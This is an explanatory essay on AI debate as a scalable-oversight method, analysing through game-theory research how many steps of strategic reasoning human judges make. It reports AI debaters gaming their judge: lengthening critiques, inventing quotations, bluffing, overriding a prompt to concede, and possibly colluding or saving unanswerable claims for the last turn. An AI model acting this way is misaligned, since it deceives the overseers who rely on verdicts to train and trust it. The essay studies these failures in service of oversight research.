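# How many levels of strategic reasoning human judges can follow in AI debate

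## Debate, judges and levels of reasoning

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot answer or check themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a judge decides which one won, and the winner gets the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check directly, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls debate the predominant protocol in that field. OpenAI's blog post about the 2018 paper, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the debaters to expert witnesses in front of a jury. Jurors who know no chemistry may still be able to tell which of two chemists argued better.

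This scheme depends on the judge, who has to assess what the debaters said and sometimes also work out why they said it, or why one of them left something unsaid. Working out a debater's reasons can take several steps, starting with what Bob expects Alice to say, then what Alice expects Bob to expect, and so on. Behavioural economists have spent about thirty years measuring how many such steps people take in games. Nobody seems to have measured this in debate judges, so for now the estimates have to come from those games, and it is uncertain how well they carry over.

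### The debate game

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version of debate. Two agents see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The judge also needs an instruction, and Irving and colleagues suggest this one: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

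Their running example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which makes Alaska look right until Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind.

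The debaters follow a single line of argument of their choosing rather than listing everything that matters about the two places, and an agent that abandons its line loses. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should have won, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. This rule keeps debates short, and it makes sense for agents after long training, when each should already be using its best argument. It would be odd in a human conversation, where changing one's mind is usually a good sign.

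Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater who lies will tend to lose to an opponent who exposes the lie, and the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. It also depends on the judge, since a refutation helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Their paper draws an analogy with complexity theory in which a weak judge can settle questions far harder than it could answer alone, but the analogy assumes that the judge never makes a mistake.

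### What the verdict is for

Debate is mainly a training method. After training, the agents can state an answer without debating. During training, a single model usually plays both sides (self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs), and the verdicts determine which ways of arguing it learns to repeat. People don't have time to judge every practice debate, so Irving and colleagues propose training a second model to predict human verdicts and having it judge most of the debates.

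In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained one Gemini model to play two roles. As Alice, it solved a mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticised the solution. A weaker AI model acted as judge, voting eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. Debate did much better at keeping the model from learning to exploit the judge's mistakes than a baseline in which the judge saw only the solution.

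It did not remove the problem, though. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. This is called judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. That judge was an AI model, and a human judge might not favour long critiques. But training will push debaters towards whatever wins, and a judge who reliably stops reasoning after one or two steps also has a weakness they could exploit.

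To find out whether an opponent helps, researchers need a comparison without one. They usually use consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. The judge sees two possible answers and questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues for one of them. Experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time. The judge can ask questions for as long as seems worthwhile before deciding. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

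Comparing debate with consultancy may overstate debate's advantage, because a consultant who has to defend a wrong answer half the time is less useful than an ordinary assistant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore used open consultancy, in which the model picks its own answer and then argues for it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that human judges became more accurate after debates but not after consultancies.

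For strategic reasoning, debate differs from consultancy in that the judge has to think about the motives of two speakers with opposed interests instead of one speaker. The judge can also learn something from how each speaker reacts to the other, including from a failure to react.

### Counting levels

The standard way to count steps of strategic thinking comes from a guessing game. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked 15 to 18 people in a classroom to each write down a number between 0 and 100. The prize of 20 Deutschmarks went to whoever came closest to some fraction of the average guess, such as two thirds.

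If the others choose at random, their average will be around 50, and the best guess is two thirds of that, about 33. If the others have worked this out too and all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and if they all guess 22, it is about 15. The sequence shrinks towards zero, which is the only equilibrium (the only outcome in which each player's guess is the best reply to everyone else's). But someone who guesses zero when everyone else guesses 33 will lose, so the winning guess depends on how many steps ahead the others have reasoned.

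The level-k model defines levels of strategic reasoning. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best response to level 1, and so on. In the two-thirds game, levels 1, 2 and 3 guess about 33, 22 and 15. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, stress that few or no real players need be at level 0. Level 0 mainly describes the naive opponent whom level-1 players imagine. In guessing games, economists usually assume that this opponent chooses at random. For games in which one player sends messages to another, Crawford and colleagues describe a level-0 sender who tells the truth and a level-0 receiver who believes the message. By analogy, a level-0 judge in a debate would take every statement at face value.

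Level-k players have a strange blind spot, in that each believes everyone else is exactly one level below. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, relaxed this. In their model a player at step k responds to a mixture of all the lower steps, in the proportions in which those players really occur, scaled up so that they add to one. The player still overlooks anyone who thinks as far or further. For the proportions they use a Poisson distribution:

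f(k) = e^(-τ) τ^k / k!

Here f(k) is the share of players who take k steps, and τ is the average number of steps. The formula expresses the idea that each extra step is harder than the last, so that fewer and fewer people take it. Camerer and colleagues found that a τ of about 1.5 fits many games. With that value, and with players ignoring their own small effect on the average, the arithmetic for the two-thirds game comes out like this:

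| Steps | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 15 | 24 |
| 4 or more | 7% | 10 or lower | 23 or lower |

The two models first differ at step 2. The level-k player expects everyone else to guess 33. The cognitive hierarchy player expects 40% of the others to guess at random and 60% to guess 33, which gives an average of 40 and a best guess of about 27. After that, the cognitive hierarchy guesses change little, because each new group of smarter opponents is a small part of the crowd.

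A third measure is the order of rationality, which Kneeland (2015) estimated for individual players in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*. A player of order 1 is rational. A player of order 2 also believes that others are rational, and a player of order 3 also believes that others hold that belief. Kneeland used a ring of players, and *Identifying high-order rationality*, a plain-language account of the experiment, explains how the ring separates the orders. One player has a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever anyone else does. Choosing your own dominant strategy requires order 1. Noticing that the person on your left has one, and choosing accordingly, requires order 2. Expecting the person on your left to notice that their own neighbour has one requires order 3.

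Levels and orders are closely related, but their numbers aren't interchangeable. An order of rationality only excludes choices. In the two-thirds game, no average can exceed 100, so order 1 excludes guesses above 67. Order 2 then excludes guesses above 44, and order 3 excludes those above 30. A level-2 player's guess of 22 is consistent with all three orders, although the player took only two steps to reach it. Inferring orders directly from guesses therefore overstates how much reasoning people did.

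### Rounds, argument depth and strategic depth

"Depth" can mean several things in a debate. One is the number of rounds, or how many times the debaters get to speak. Another is argument depth, the number of layers of claim, objection and reply. Irving and colleagues describe how an answer can have flaws, and those flaws can have flaws of their own. A third is strategic depth, the number of steps a person, here the judge, takes in reasoning about what the other side expects.

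The vacation debate had four statements, each answering the one before, so its argument depth was four. If Bob had used three turns to say that Alaska is cold, far away and expensive, without a reply from Alice, the debate would still have had four statements but a depth of only two, because all three objections would have answered Alice's first claim.

Even a long debate can require zero levels of strategic reasoning from the judge. Irving and colleagues treat a game of Go as a debate about which opening move was best. A professional game can run to hundreds of moves, each a reply to the last, yet a novice can judge it by checking the rules and counting the score, which doesn't depend on what either player expected of the other.

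In their photograph game, by contrast, two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each may reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. Alice claims that a certain pixel is green. If that is false, Bob can reveal the pixel and win immediately. So if Bob doesn't reveal it, the judge should conclude that Alice told the truth. The exchange is very short, but the judge has to think about what Bob would have done if the claim had been false.

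Three turns are enough to go further. Suppose the question is whether a tenant may leave before the lease ends, and only the debaters have read the lease. Alice says that clause 14 lets the tenant leave early and that nothing else in the lease overrides it. Bob replies that clause 14 requires three months' notice. In the third and last turn, Alice answers that a tenant who gives notice still leaves early.

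Alice is clearly right about the notice, so the verdict depends on her claim that nothing overrides clause 14, which Bob didn't address. A level 0 judge believes the claim because Alice made it. At level 1, the judge doubts it, because Alice would say it even if it were false, hoping the judge would trust her. At level 2, the judge believes it again, because Bob also knows this and would surely have quoted an overriding clause if there were one. At level 3, the judge wonders whether Alice deliberately worded the point about clause 14 loosely, expecting Bob to waste his only reply on it. A strong opponent wouldn't do that, so the judge must now also assess Bob's skill. The levels could be numbered differently, but the verdict would still flip at each one.

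The example also shows that verdicts alone are poor evidence of how deeply a judge reasons, because the judge at level 0 and the judge at the second step both side with Alice. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, faced the same problem with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Two people may both plan never to cooperate, one because she expects the others to choose at random and the other because she expects them never to cooperate either. To tell the two apart, Gill and Rosokha needed data on what the players believed about their opponents.

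In a longer version of this debate, Alice and Bob have forty turns and can show the judge the text of the lease. Bob cites clause 22, Alice says that it covers only shops, Bob disputes the definition of a shop, and eventually they arrive at one sentence that the judge can read. This version has more than ten times as many statements and many more layers, but the judge can decide it without considering anyone's motives.

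More rounds can therefore make the judge's strategic task easier, if they let Bob contest a claim that the judge would otherwise have to interpret. But they can also make the debate harder to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which a person can follow only three at a time. Experiments on the number of rounds have used AI judges, with mixed results. Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from their debates and found no measurable change in the judges' performance, while Kenton and colleagues found that an extra round could make up for a weaker judge. Neither experiment varied how much the judge had to infer about the debaters, so neither measures strategic depth.

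Even the vacation debate requires a little strategic reasoning from the judge. After hearing about expedited passports, the judge still doesn't know whether Bali has some further flaw. The debate ends because Alice resigns, and the judge has to infer from this that Alice, who wanted to win, had nothing better to say.

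## What the judge has to infer about the debaters

Some debates require the judge to infer more about the debaters than the vacation debate did. The extra inferences are easiest to see when the judge can check almost nothing directly. Suppose the question is what 3, 8, 5, 4, 9, 2, 1 and 4 add up to, and the judge can add two numbers but not a longer list. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, used a problem like this in 2020 to ask how a judge should decide debates.

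Alice says that the total is 37, because the first four numbers add up to 20 and the last four to 17. Bob says that it is 36, because the last four add up to 16. He doesn't mention the first four. The judge can confirm that 20 and 17 make 37 and that 20 and 16 make 36, but can't tell whether the first four numbers really add up to 20. (They do, and Bob is right about the total.)

### A ladder of judging

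As with the lease, the judge could read Alice's claim about the first four numbers in at least four ways:

- At step 0, the judge believes the claim because Alice made it.
- At step 1, the judge discounts it, because Alice wants to win and would have stated any subtotals that fit her answer.
- At step 2, the judge thinks that 20 is probably right, because Bob wants to win too and didn't dispute it.
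- At step 3, the judge considers that both debaters know how judges read silence. Alice may have put a mistake where Bob was unlikely to look, and Bob may have let a false claim pass because he had a better use for his turn.

This ladder is only a device for keeping the inferences apart, and it does not come from the research on debate. The numbering depends on what counts as step 0. If step 0 were a judge who flips a coin, like the random level-0 player in guessing games, believing Alice would be step 1 and every other step would also move up by one.

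The steps don't translate exactly into orders of rationality either. Drawing a conclusion from Bob's silence seems to take at least order 3, because the judge has to be rational, believe that Bob is rational, and believe that Bob expects the judge to respond sensibly to a good refutation. Without that last belief, the judge has no reason to think Bob would have refuted anything.

As in the guessing game, the judge's best step depends on how far ahead the debaters are thinking, so a higher step can be worse. If Alice and Bob are simply stating what they believe, a judge who looks for traps will reject claims that a credulous judge would rightly accept.

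### How much an uncontested claim is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far silence should move a judge who reads it at step 2:

P(true | silence) = p(1 − t) / [p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the probability the judge gave the claim beforehand, t is the chance that the opponent attacks it if it is true, and f is the chance that the opponent attacks it if it is false.

Suppose the judge starts by giving a claim a 0.5 probability of being true, and thinks that Bob attacks 90% of false claims and 20% of true ones. Out of 100 claims, 50 are true and 50 are false. Bob leaves 40 of the true ones and 5 of the false ones alone, so an uncontested claim is true in 40 cases out of 45, and the judge's belief should rise to about 0.89. If the judge instead thinks Bob attacks only 30% of false claims, Bob would leave 35 of them alone, and the belief should rise only to 40 out of 75, or about 0.53.

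The same arithmetic gives the value of an attack. All the rates in this table are invented for illustration, and the judge always starts at 0.5:

| Opponent | Attacks false claims | Attacks true claims | Belief after silence | Belief after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 20% | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| Misses most flaws | 30% | 20% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Attacks almost everything | 95% | 90% | 0.67 | 0.49 |

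An opponent who attacks almost everything makes attacks nearly worthless as evidence. Silence still means something, but the judge will rarely see any.

So the judge needs a fair idea of how this particular opponent behaves, and that behaviour changes during debate training. Kenton and colleagues found that Bob, their critic, often conceded early in training but rarely did later. They had tried prompting Bob to confirm correct solutions, but Bob's reward rose with every vote against Alice, and training overrode the prompt. In their blog post, they compare the ideal Bob to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the truth, and they accept that Bob may lie. They don't report the rates needed for the table, but Bob seems to have moved towards the bottom row. A judge who had learned from early debates how much to trust Bob's objections would trust them too much later.

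Elasky and colleagues used a different critic, which could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. Most of its mistakes were endorsements of wrong answers rather than invented objections. Agreement isn't quite the same as silence, but similar reasoning applies, and a judge should have trusted this critic's agreement less than its disagreement.

The AI judges don't seem to have weighed the critic's word in this way. In the model pairings where debate helped, the judges' scores were within three percentage points of the critic's. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that for one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They suspect that the judge was mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's view, although it was prompted to check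 for itself. The cases a critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, so some of the gap would exist even if the judge checked for itself.

A judge at step 2 also assumes that the opponent was able to attack and wanted to. But Bob may not have had room. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words or fewer, and a critic who doubts ten steps of a proof can't explain ten objections in that space. Bob may also be sure that an argument is wrong but unable to find the flaw, a problem that debate researchers call obfuscated arguments. Or he may not be trying to win. Kenton and colleagues warn that AI systems that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge, in which case the judge could infer nothing from Bob's silence.

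The risk of error also grows over a long debate. In a debate about the sum of 1,024 numbers, Alice splits the list in half and gives a subtotal for each half, Bob disputes one of them, Alice splits that half again, and so on. After nine splits they are arguing about two numbers, which the judge can add. By then the judge has also accepted nine subtotals, covering the other 1,022 numbers, only because Bob didn't dispute them. If each is 89% likely to be right, and the nine are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 35%. To be 90% sure of all nine, the judge would need to be almost 99% sure of each. Independence is too simple an assumption, because an honest debater's subtotals would tend to be right together, but an opponent reliable enough for the judge to trust one undisputed subtotal may still not be reliable enough for the judge to trust all nine.

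Step 3 changes the rate that belongs in the formula. Suppose Bob catches 90% of false claims in general, but Alice knows what he tends to miss and lies only there. He might then catch only 30% of the false claims she makes. A judge who relies on Bob's general record will give her uncontested claims a 0.89 probability of being true, when the correct probability is 0.53.

Whether people make even the step 2 inference is a separate matter, which economists have studied in experiments on disclosure.

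### Voting for the likelier answer

Demski argued that judges train debaters badly if they use Bayes' rule to work out what to believe and then vote accordingly. This approach seems natural, and Demski called it the honest strategy. In Demski's view, a judging rule has to make truth-telling the best strategy once training has settled down, and give useful feedback before then. A person also has to be plausibly able to follow the rule, both when the debaters are still bad and when they have become good.

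Early in training, the debaters make mistakes all the time, so neither Alice's subtotals nor Bob's objections to them are credible. Alice gains nothing by splitting the sum into two halves, because the judge has no reason to believe either subtotal. Bob gains little by catching Alice in an error, because his own answer may be just as wrong. An argument that is better than earlier ones, but not good enough to change the judge's mind, gets no reward. So if the judge votes honestly, the debaters have little reason to start splitting sums into halves, which is what they are supposed to learn.

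Demski saw the opposite problem arising late in training. Suppose Alice always answers first and Bob has to give a different answer. Once the debaters are good, Alice will usually pick the true answer, leaving Bob with a false one. A judge who notices this will start to side with Alice whatever Bob says. If Alice has been right in 95% of past debates, the odds in her favour are 19 to 1 before anyone speaks. An objection from the careful opponent in the table is 4.5 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, so it lowers the odds to about 4 to 1. The honest judge still votes for Alice, which is the right bet, but it means Alice could now start lying and keep winning. Demski illustrated this with a comic debate in which the first debater refuses to break down the sum because the judge trusts whoever goes first.

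Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended honest judging. For the early problem, she proposed giving the system more to learn from than wins and losses. Developers could first train it on debates between people, or let it observe people until it could predict their verdicts. For the late problem, she would use yes-or-no questions and assign one debater to each side. The first speaker would then no longer tend to be right, so the judge would not learn to expect that.

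Demski agreed that assigned sides would remove most of the worry about misplaced trust. But one debater would then always have to defend the wrong answer, so we could no longer hope that both would tell the truth. We would have to hope that the debate exposes false claims before time runs out. Many important questions also don't have a yes-or-no answer. Demski also suggested still letting debaters choose their own answers but hiding from the judge who answered first, although the debaters might then argue about who it was.

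The DeepMind experiments bear on this disagreement, at least for AI judges. Kenton and colleagues' judge voted on whether Alice's final answer was correct, which is honest judging, and its votes were used to train Alice. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at about 75%, against 73% when she trained without a critic, and it held up better afterwards. But the judge never changed during training, so it could not learn to trust Alice in the way Demski feared. It could also solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, whereas Demski's argument is about a judge who can't add up the list, so the results are only mildly reassuring for that case.

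### Two simpler rules

Judges who vote honestly do not reliably punish a debater for saying something false, so Demski considered rules that would. Under one, taken from competitive school debating, a claim stands if nobody refutes it, a refuted claim falls unless someone refutes the refutation, and so on. The judge must then treat the step 2 inference as certain and hold a belief of 1 where the careful opponent in the table would justify 0.89.

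Demski quickly rejected the rule because it rewards whoever speaks last, as the list of eight numbers shows. Bob says the last four numbers add up to 16. Alice, in the final turn, says they don't. Nobody refutes her, so her denial stands and she wins with a total of 37. If Bob had spoken last, he would have won in the same way. Bob had no chance to attack Alice's last statement whether it was true or false, so f and t in Bayes' rule are both zero, and his silence should not change the judge's belief.

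Under the other rule, the first debater to say something false loses. A statement counts as false if the judge thinks it is wrong, perhaps after hearing the opponent's arguments. If neither debater says anything false, the judge votes honestly. Demski liked this rule at first. It fits Irving and colleagues' remark that a debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii should lose, and it seems to push debaters to stay honest for longer and longer.

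This rule gives the debaters no reason to explain themselves, though. If Alice says "37" and stops, the judge can't catch her in a falsehood, because the judge can't add the list. Bob may offer subtotals for 36, but each one is another statement that could turn out to be false. The judge can't infer anything from silence either, since the rule counts an opponent's arguments only as far as the judge can follow them and gives no credit for an unrefuted claim. The safest strategy is to say very little, so the debate never reaches the pair of numbers that the judge could have added.

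### Judging by the time that remains

Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, replied that what the judge infers from silence should depend on how many rounds are left. With no rounds left, the judge makes a best guess. If there are N + 1 rounds left and nobody challenges anything, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended every statement in a debate of N rounds. If somebody does challenge a statement, the debaters spend the remaining rounds on it.

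In the sum example, the judge can check a claim about two numbers with no rounds left. With one round left, the debaters can settle a claim about four, because Alice gives two subtotals, Bob picks the one he thinks is wrong, and the judge adds that pair. Each further round doubles the length, so N rounds are enough for a list of 2^(N+1) numbers. If Bob lets a claim about four numbers pass with one round left, the judge can take it as true under this rule, because Bob could easily have won by challenging a false claim. If he lets a claim about 512 numbers pass with one round left, the judge learns little, because one round wouldn't have settled it.

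Christiano's rule also covers a debater who refuses to explain. If Bob supports his answer and Alice neither supports hers nor challenges his, Bob wins. Bob's support might be dishonest, and early in training it often will be, but Alice can learn to challenge it. After that, debaters benefit only from offering support that survives a challenge.

Christiano's instruction spares the judge a long chain of reasoning about why to trust Bob's silence on a long list. Alice won't lie about the sum of two numbers, because the judge can add them. Bob can therefore expose a lie about four numbers, so his silence about four is informative. That makes it possible to expose a lie about eight, and so on, up to nine links for a list of 1,024. Few judges would work through that. The instruction lets them assume the result, which takes no more strategic reasoning than step 2, and perhaps less, but they have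 to trust whoever wrote it.

Christiano admitted that the assumption is false at the beginning of training. Even at the end, it overstates what the judge knows, because the judge knows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge. He said that how much a judge can conclude when two answers survive a debate of a given depth is an open research question. In practice, he wrote, OpenAI's judges got a simpler instruction, to assume that both debaters' answers were reasonable.

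Demski also worried that a dishonest debater might support each claim with another in a circle too long to trace within the debate, or keep adding reasons without ever reaching one that the judge can check. Christiano answered that a judge with no rounds left should accept only what is self-evident and stay unsure about the rest. Doubt about those claims extends to the claims they support, so a circular argument should leave the judge unconvinced. This seems right if the judge does stay unsure, but a judge who gives some credit to every confident statement would still be persuaded by a circular argument.

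### The last round

In Christiano's version, the debaters know how long the debate will last. Demski objected that they could then save indefensible statements for the end, when nobody can answer them. One turn earlier, they could make statements that nobody can refute in one turn, and in the turn before that, statements that nobody can refute in two.

The judge can respond by ignoring the last turn. But then the judge also ignores any answer to the second-to-last turn, which makes that turn unanswerable, so the judge should ignore it too. If everyone reasons this way all the way back to the first turn, the judge ignores the whole debate. How far back this goes in practice depends on how many steps of reasoning the judge and the debaters take, as in the two-thirds game.

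Christiano's rule stops this chain if the judge can check the last statements. A judge who can add 9 and 2 doesn't need to hear a rebuttal to the claim that they make 11, so the last turn is still useful, and so is the turn before it. The problem is serious when the debate ends on a claim that the judge has to take on trust.

Demski suggested ending the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every turn. Nobody then knows in advance which turn will be the last, and every statement faces the same expected amount of further scrutiny. Suppose the chance of stopping is 10%, and Bob exposes 90% of lies if he gets another turn. In a known final turn, a lie that the judge can't check always survives. With a random end, there is only a 19% chance that the debate stops before Bob can respond or that he responds and fails to expose the lie.

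Stopping at random makes many debates too short. If a debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each turn, only 39% of debates reach a tenth turn, so an honest debater who needs ten turns to make an argument will often be unable to finish. Lowering the chance of stopping makes debates longer, which takes more of the judge's time. The judge also still has to remember that the last statement went unanswered only because the debate ended.

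In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. Bob, who spoke last, began inventing quotations and accusing Alice of misreading the problem. When Alice got a rebuttal after him, she began to use capital letters and accusations herself, so having the last word seems to explain some of this behavior. It can't have been the whole reason, because Bob went on bluffing in much the same way even though Alice could now reply, and a judge who is easy to bluff may be enough to make debaters try it.

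### What a conceded objection means

Debaters can also admit that an objection is right, and the judge has to decide how to interpret the admission. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people about physics puzzles, which a team at OpenAI ran in late 2019. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. Under the team's rules, a debater who faced an objection either conceded or challenged it, and a challenged objection could become the subject of the next round.

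Sometimes a debate ended early because nothing was left in dispute. The instructions then told the judge to assume that any conceded objection would, more likely than not, have seemed valid if the two sides had debated it. The judge was also to assume that no other claim was open to an obvious objection the judge would probably have accepted. For example, if Alice concedes that the last four numbers add up to 16, the judge counts that against her. Nobody objected to the 20, so the judge accepts it.

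Judges are instructed to treat a conceded objection as probably valid, but Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure this is not a correct description" of how a judge should update. They give the example of a dishonest debater who has a 10% chance of winning. That debater should raise any objection with more than a 10% chance of success, so suppose there is a bad one that would succeed 15% of the time. If the honest debater challenges it, the whole debate depends on it, and the honest side wins 85% of the time. If conceding would leave the honest side with an 88% chance, the honest debater should concede. The judge would then treat the objection as probably valid, even though the judge would have rejected it 85% of the time if it had been challenged.

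A judge at step 3 would anticipate this and give concessions less weight. Conceding would then hurt a debater less, so debaters would concede more bad objections, and the judge should give concessions even less weight. As Barnes and colleagues put it, the judge's update should depend on how the debaters decide, and their decision depends on how the judge will update. Game theorists would look for an equilibrium, where the update and the decision are consistent with each other. The OpenAI team instead picked a fixed assumption that a person could remember, knowing that it was probably wrong.

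Barnes and colleagues also told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. The judge can then accept whatever both sides agree on, and one proven lie decides the debate. The assumption held in their experiments because one debater was assigned to be honest, but nothing guarantees it when two copies of a half-trained model argue. They argue that honesty is still the best strategy as long as an honest debater beats every kind of dishonest one more than half the time, however badly the judge handles a debate between two liars. They concede that the problem may affect training, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a model that lies constantly no reason to lie a little less.

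## How many steps people take in games

Interpreting Bob's silence is step 2 on the ladder of judging. Estimates of how many people take at least two steps range from about 17% to 82%, partly because people and games differ and partly because the methods count steps differently.

### Guessing games

In Nagel's guessing game, hardly anyone began with the equilibrium guess of zero. Crawford and colleagues write that in this and similar experiments, first guesses clustered around the numbers that one, two or three steps would give, and the clusters moved when the fraction changed. People who aimed for the equilibrium and made random mistakes wouldn't produce such clusters, so this is good evidence that people reason in steps. But each person gives only one first guess, and someone who guesses 22 may have picked it because they like the number, not because they reasoned in steps.

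Camerer and colleagues estimated τ, the average number of steps people take, for 66 of Nagel's students. These students guessed 37.2 on average when the target was two thirds of the average guess. The best-fitting τ was 1.1, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.5. In their Poisson model, a τ of 1.1 means that 30% of people take at least two steps, and the confidence interval for τ corresponds to a range of 16% to 44%.

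They did the same for 23 other samples. The estimates ranged from 0 to 4.9, with an average of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. These are some of the groups:

| Group | People | Average guess | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech board | 73 | 42.6 | 0.5 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |
| Nagel's students | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| US high school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
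| Economics PhDs | 16 | 27.4 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |

Running a company doesn't seem to help much, but training in this kind of problem does. The newspaper readers had chosen to enter a contest, so they were probably unusually keen on puzzles. Debate judges with analytical training might also take more steps than Nagel's students, although a low guess can mean that a player expects clever opponents. Money matters too, since in a version of the game with an equilibrium of 72, τ was about twice as high with stakes of $4 per player per round as with stakes of $1.

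People also miss steps they could easily take. When only two people play the two-thirds game, the lower guess always wins, so zero is the best guess whatever the other player does. For example, if the guesses are 0 and 60, the average is 30, and two thirds of that is 20, which is closer to 0. A player can see this without predicting the opponent's guess. Yet in this version, 24 students at Pasadena City College guessed 54 on average, and 24 at Caltech guessed 22 on average.

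Arad and Rubinstein's 11–20 money request game (2012) makes the steps much easier to see. Two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 shekels and receive it. A player who asks for one shekel less than the other gets another 20. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, so one step leads to 19, two steps to 18 and three steps to 17. Of 108 students, 6% asked for 20, 12% for 19, 30% for 18, 32% for 17 and the remaining 20% for less. If each shekel below 20 counts as a step, 82% took at least two. Some who asked for 16 or less were probably guessing rather than taking four or more steps, but the students who asked for 17 or 18 still make up 62% of the total, about twice the estimate for Nagel's students.

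Camerer and colleagues also fitted their model to 60 other games, most of them small payoff tables in which two players choose at the same time. The median τ was 1.55, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. A τ of 0.98 means that 26% of people take at least two steps, and a τ of 2.21 means that 65% do. The usual figure of 1.5, which gives 44%, is therefore a middle value for games that differ a lot.

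Their remark about signalling games, in which one player learns something from another's choice, is probably the most relevant to debate. In unpublished data, they estimated a τ below 1 for these games. They suggest that inferring what a choice reveals about the person who made it takes more working memory than calculating payoffs. Debate judges have to make this kind of inference when they ask why Bob attacked one claim and not another. If τ were 1, only 26% of judges would take two or more steps.

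### How well the models predict

Camerer and colleagues suggested an average of 1.5 steps (τ = 1.5) as a rough guess for new games, and later writers often treated it as an established finding. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, tested it on 13,863 choices from 142 two-player games in ten earlier experiments. Using the same Poisson model, they estimated τ at between 0.70 and 0.76, which would mean that nearly half of people take no steps and only about 17% take two or more.

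They mainly wanted to find out which model best predicts what people do in games it has not seen. They estimated each model's parameters on nine tenths of the games, then checked the probability it gave to people's choices in the rest. Equilibrium predicted badly, and in 82% of the games at least one person chose something that no equilibrium allowed. Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy did about equally well, so it made little difference whether a model assumed that players respond only to the level just below them or to a mixture of all lower levels.

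A model called quantal level-k did best overall. It limits the number of steps, as level-k does, but also assumes that people make mistakes, more often when the mistake loses them little money. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that people who take at least one step make no mistakes. If a player takes two steps and then picks an option that pays a few cents less than the best one, the model may treat the choice as random, which probably lowers τ. When Wright and Leyton-Brown added quantal level-k's kind of mistakes to the cognitive hierarchy model, they got a τ of 1.12, with 31% of people taking at least two steps.

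Even then, about a third of the players were at step 0, far more than in the earlier work that Crawford and colleagues reviewed, where the estimated share was usually zero or small. Wright and Leyton-Brown think researchers should take seriously the possibility that many people really don't think strategically. The disagreement matters for debate because the step 0 judge in the lease example believes whatever Alice says.

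More recent work suggests that no single value of τ fits every game. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (2025), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues collected more than 90,000 choices in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. A neural network trained on these choices predicted them better than the leading theories did. The researchers then modified the network to make it interpretable, and found that how well people reason about others depends heavily on how complex the game is. This fits the contrast between the two-thirds game and the 11–20 game, which require similar reasoning that people find easier when the numbers are simple.

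### Isolating each order with a ring

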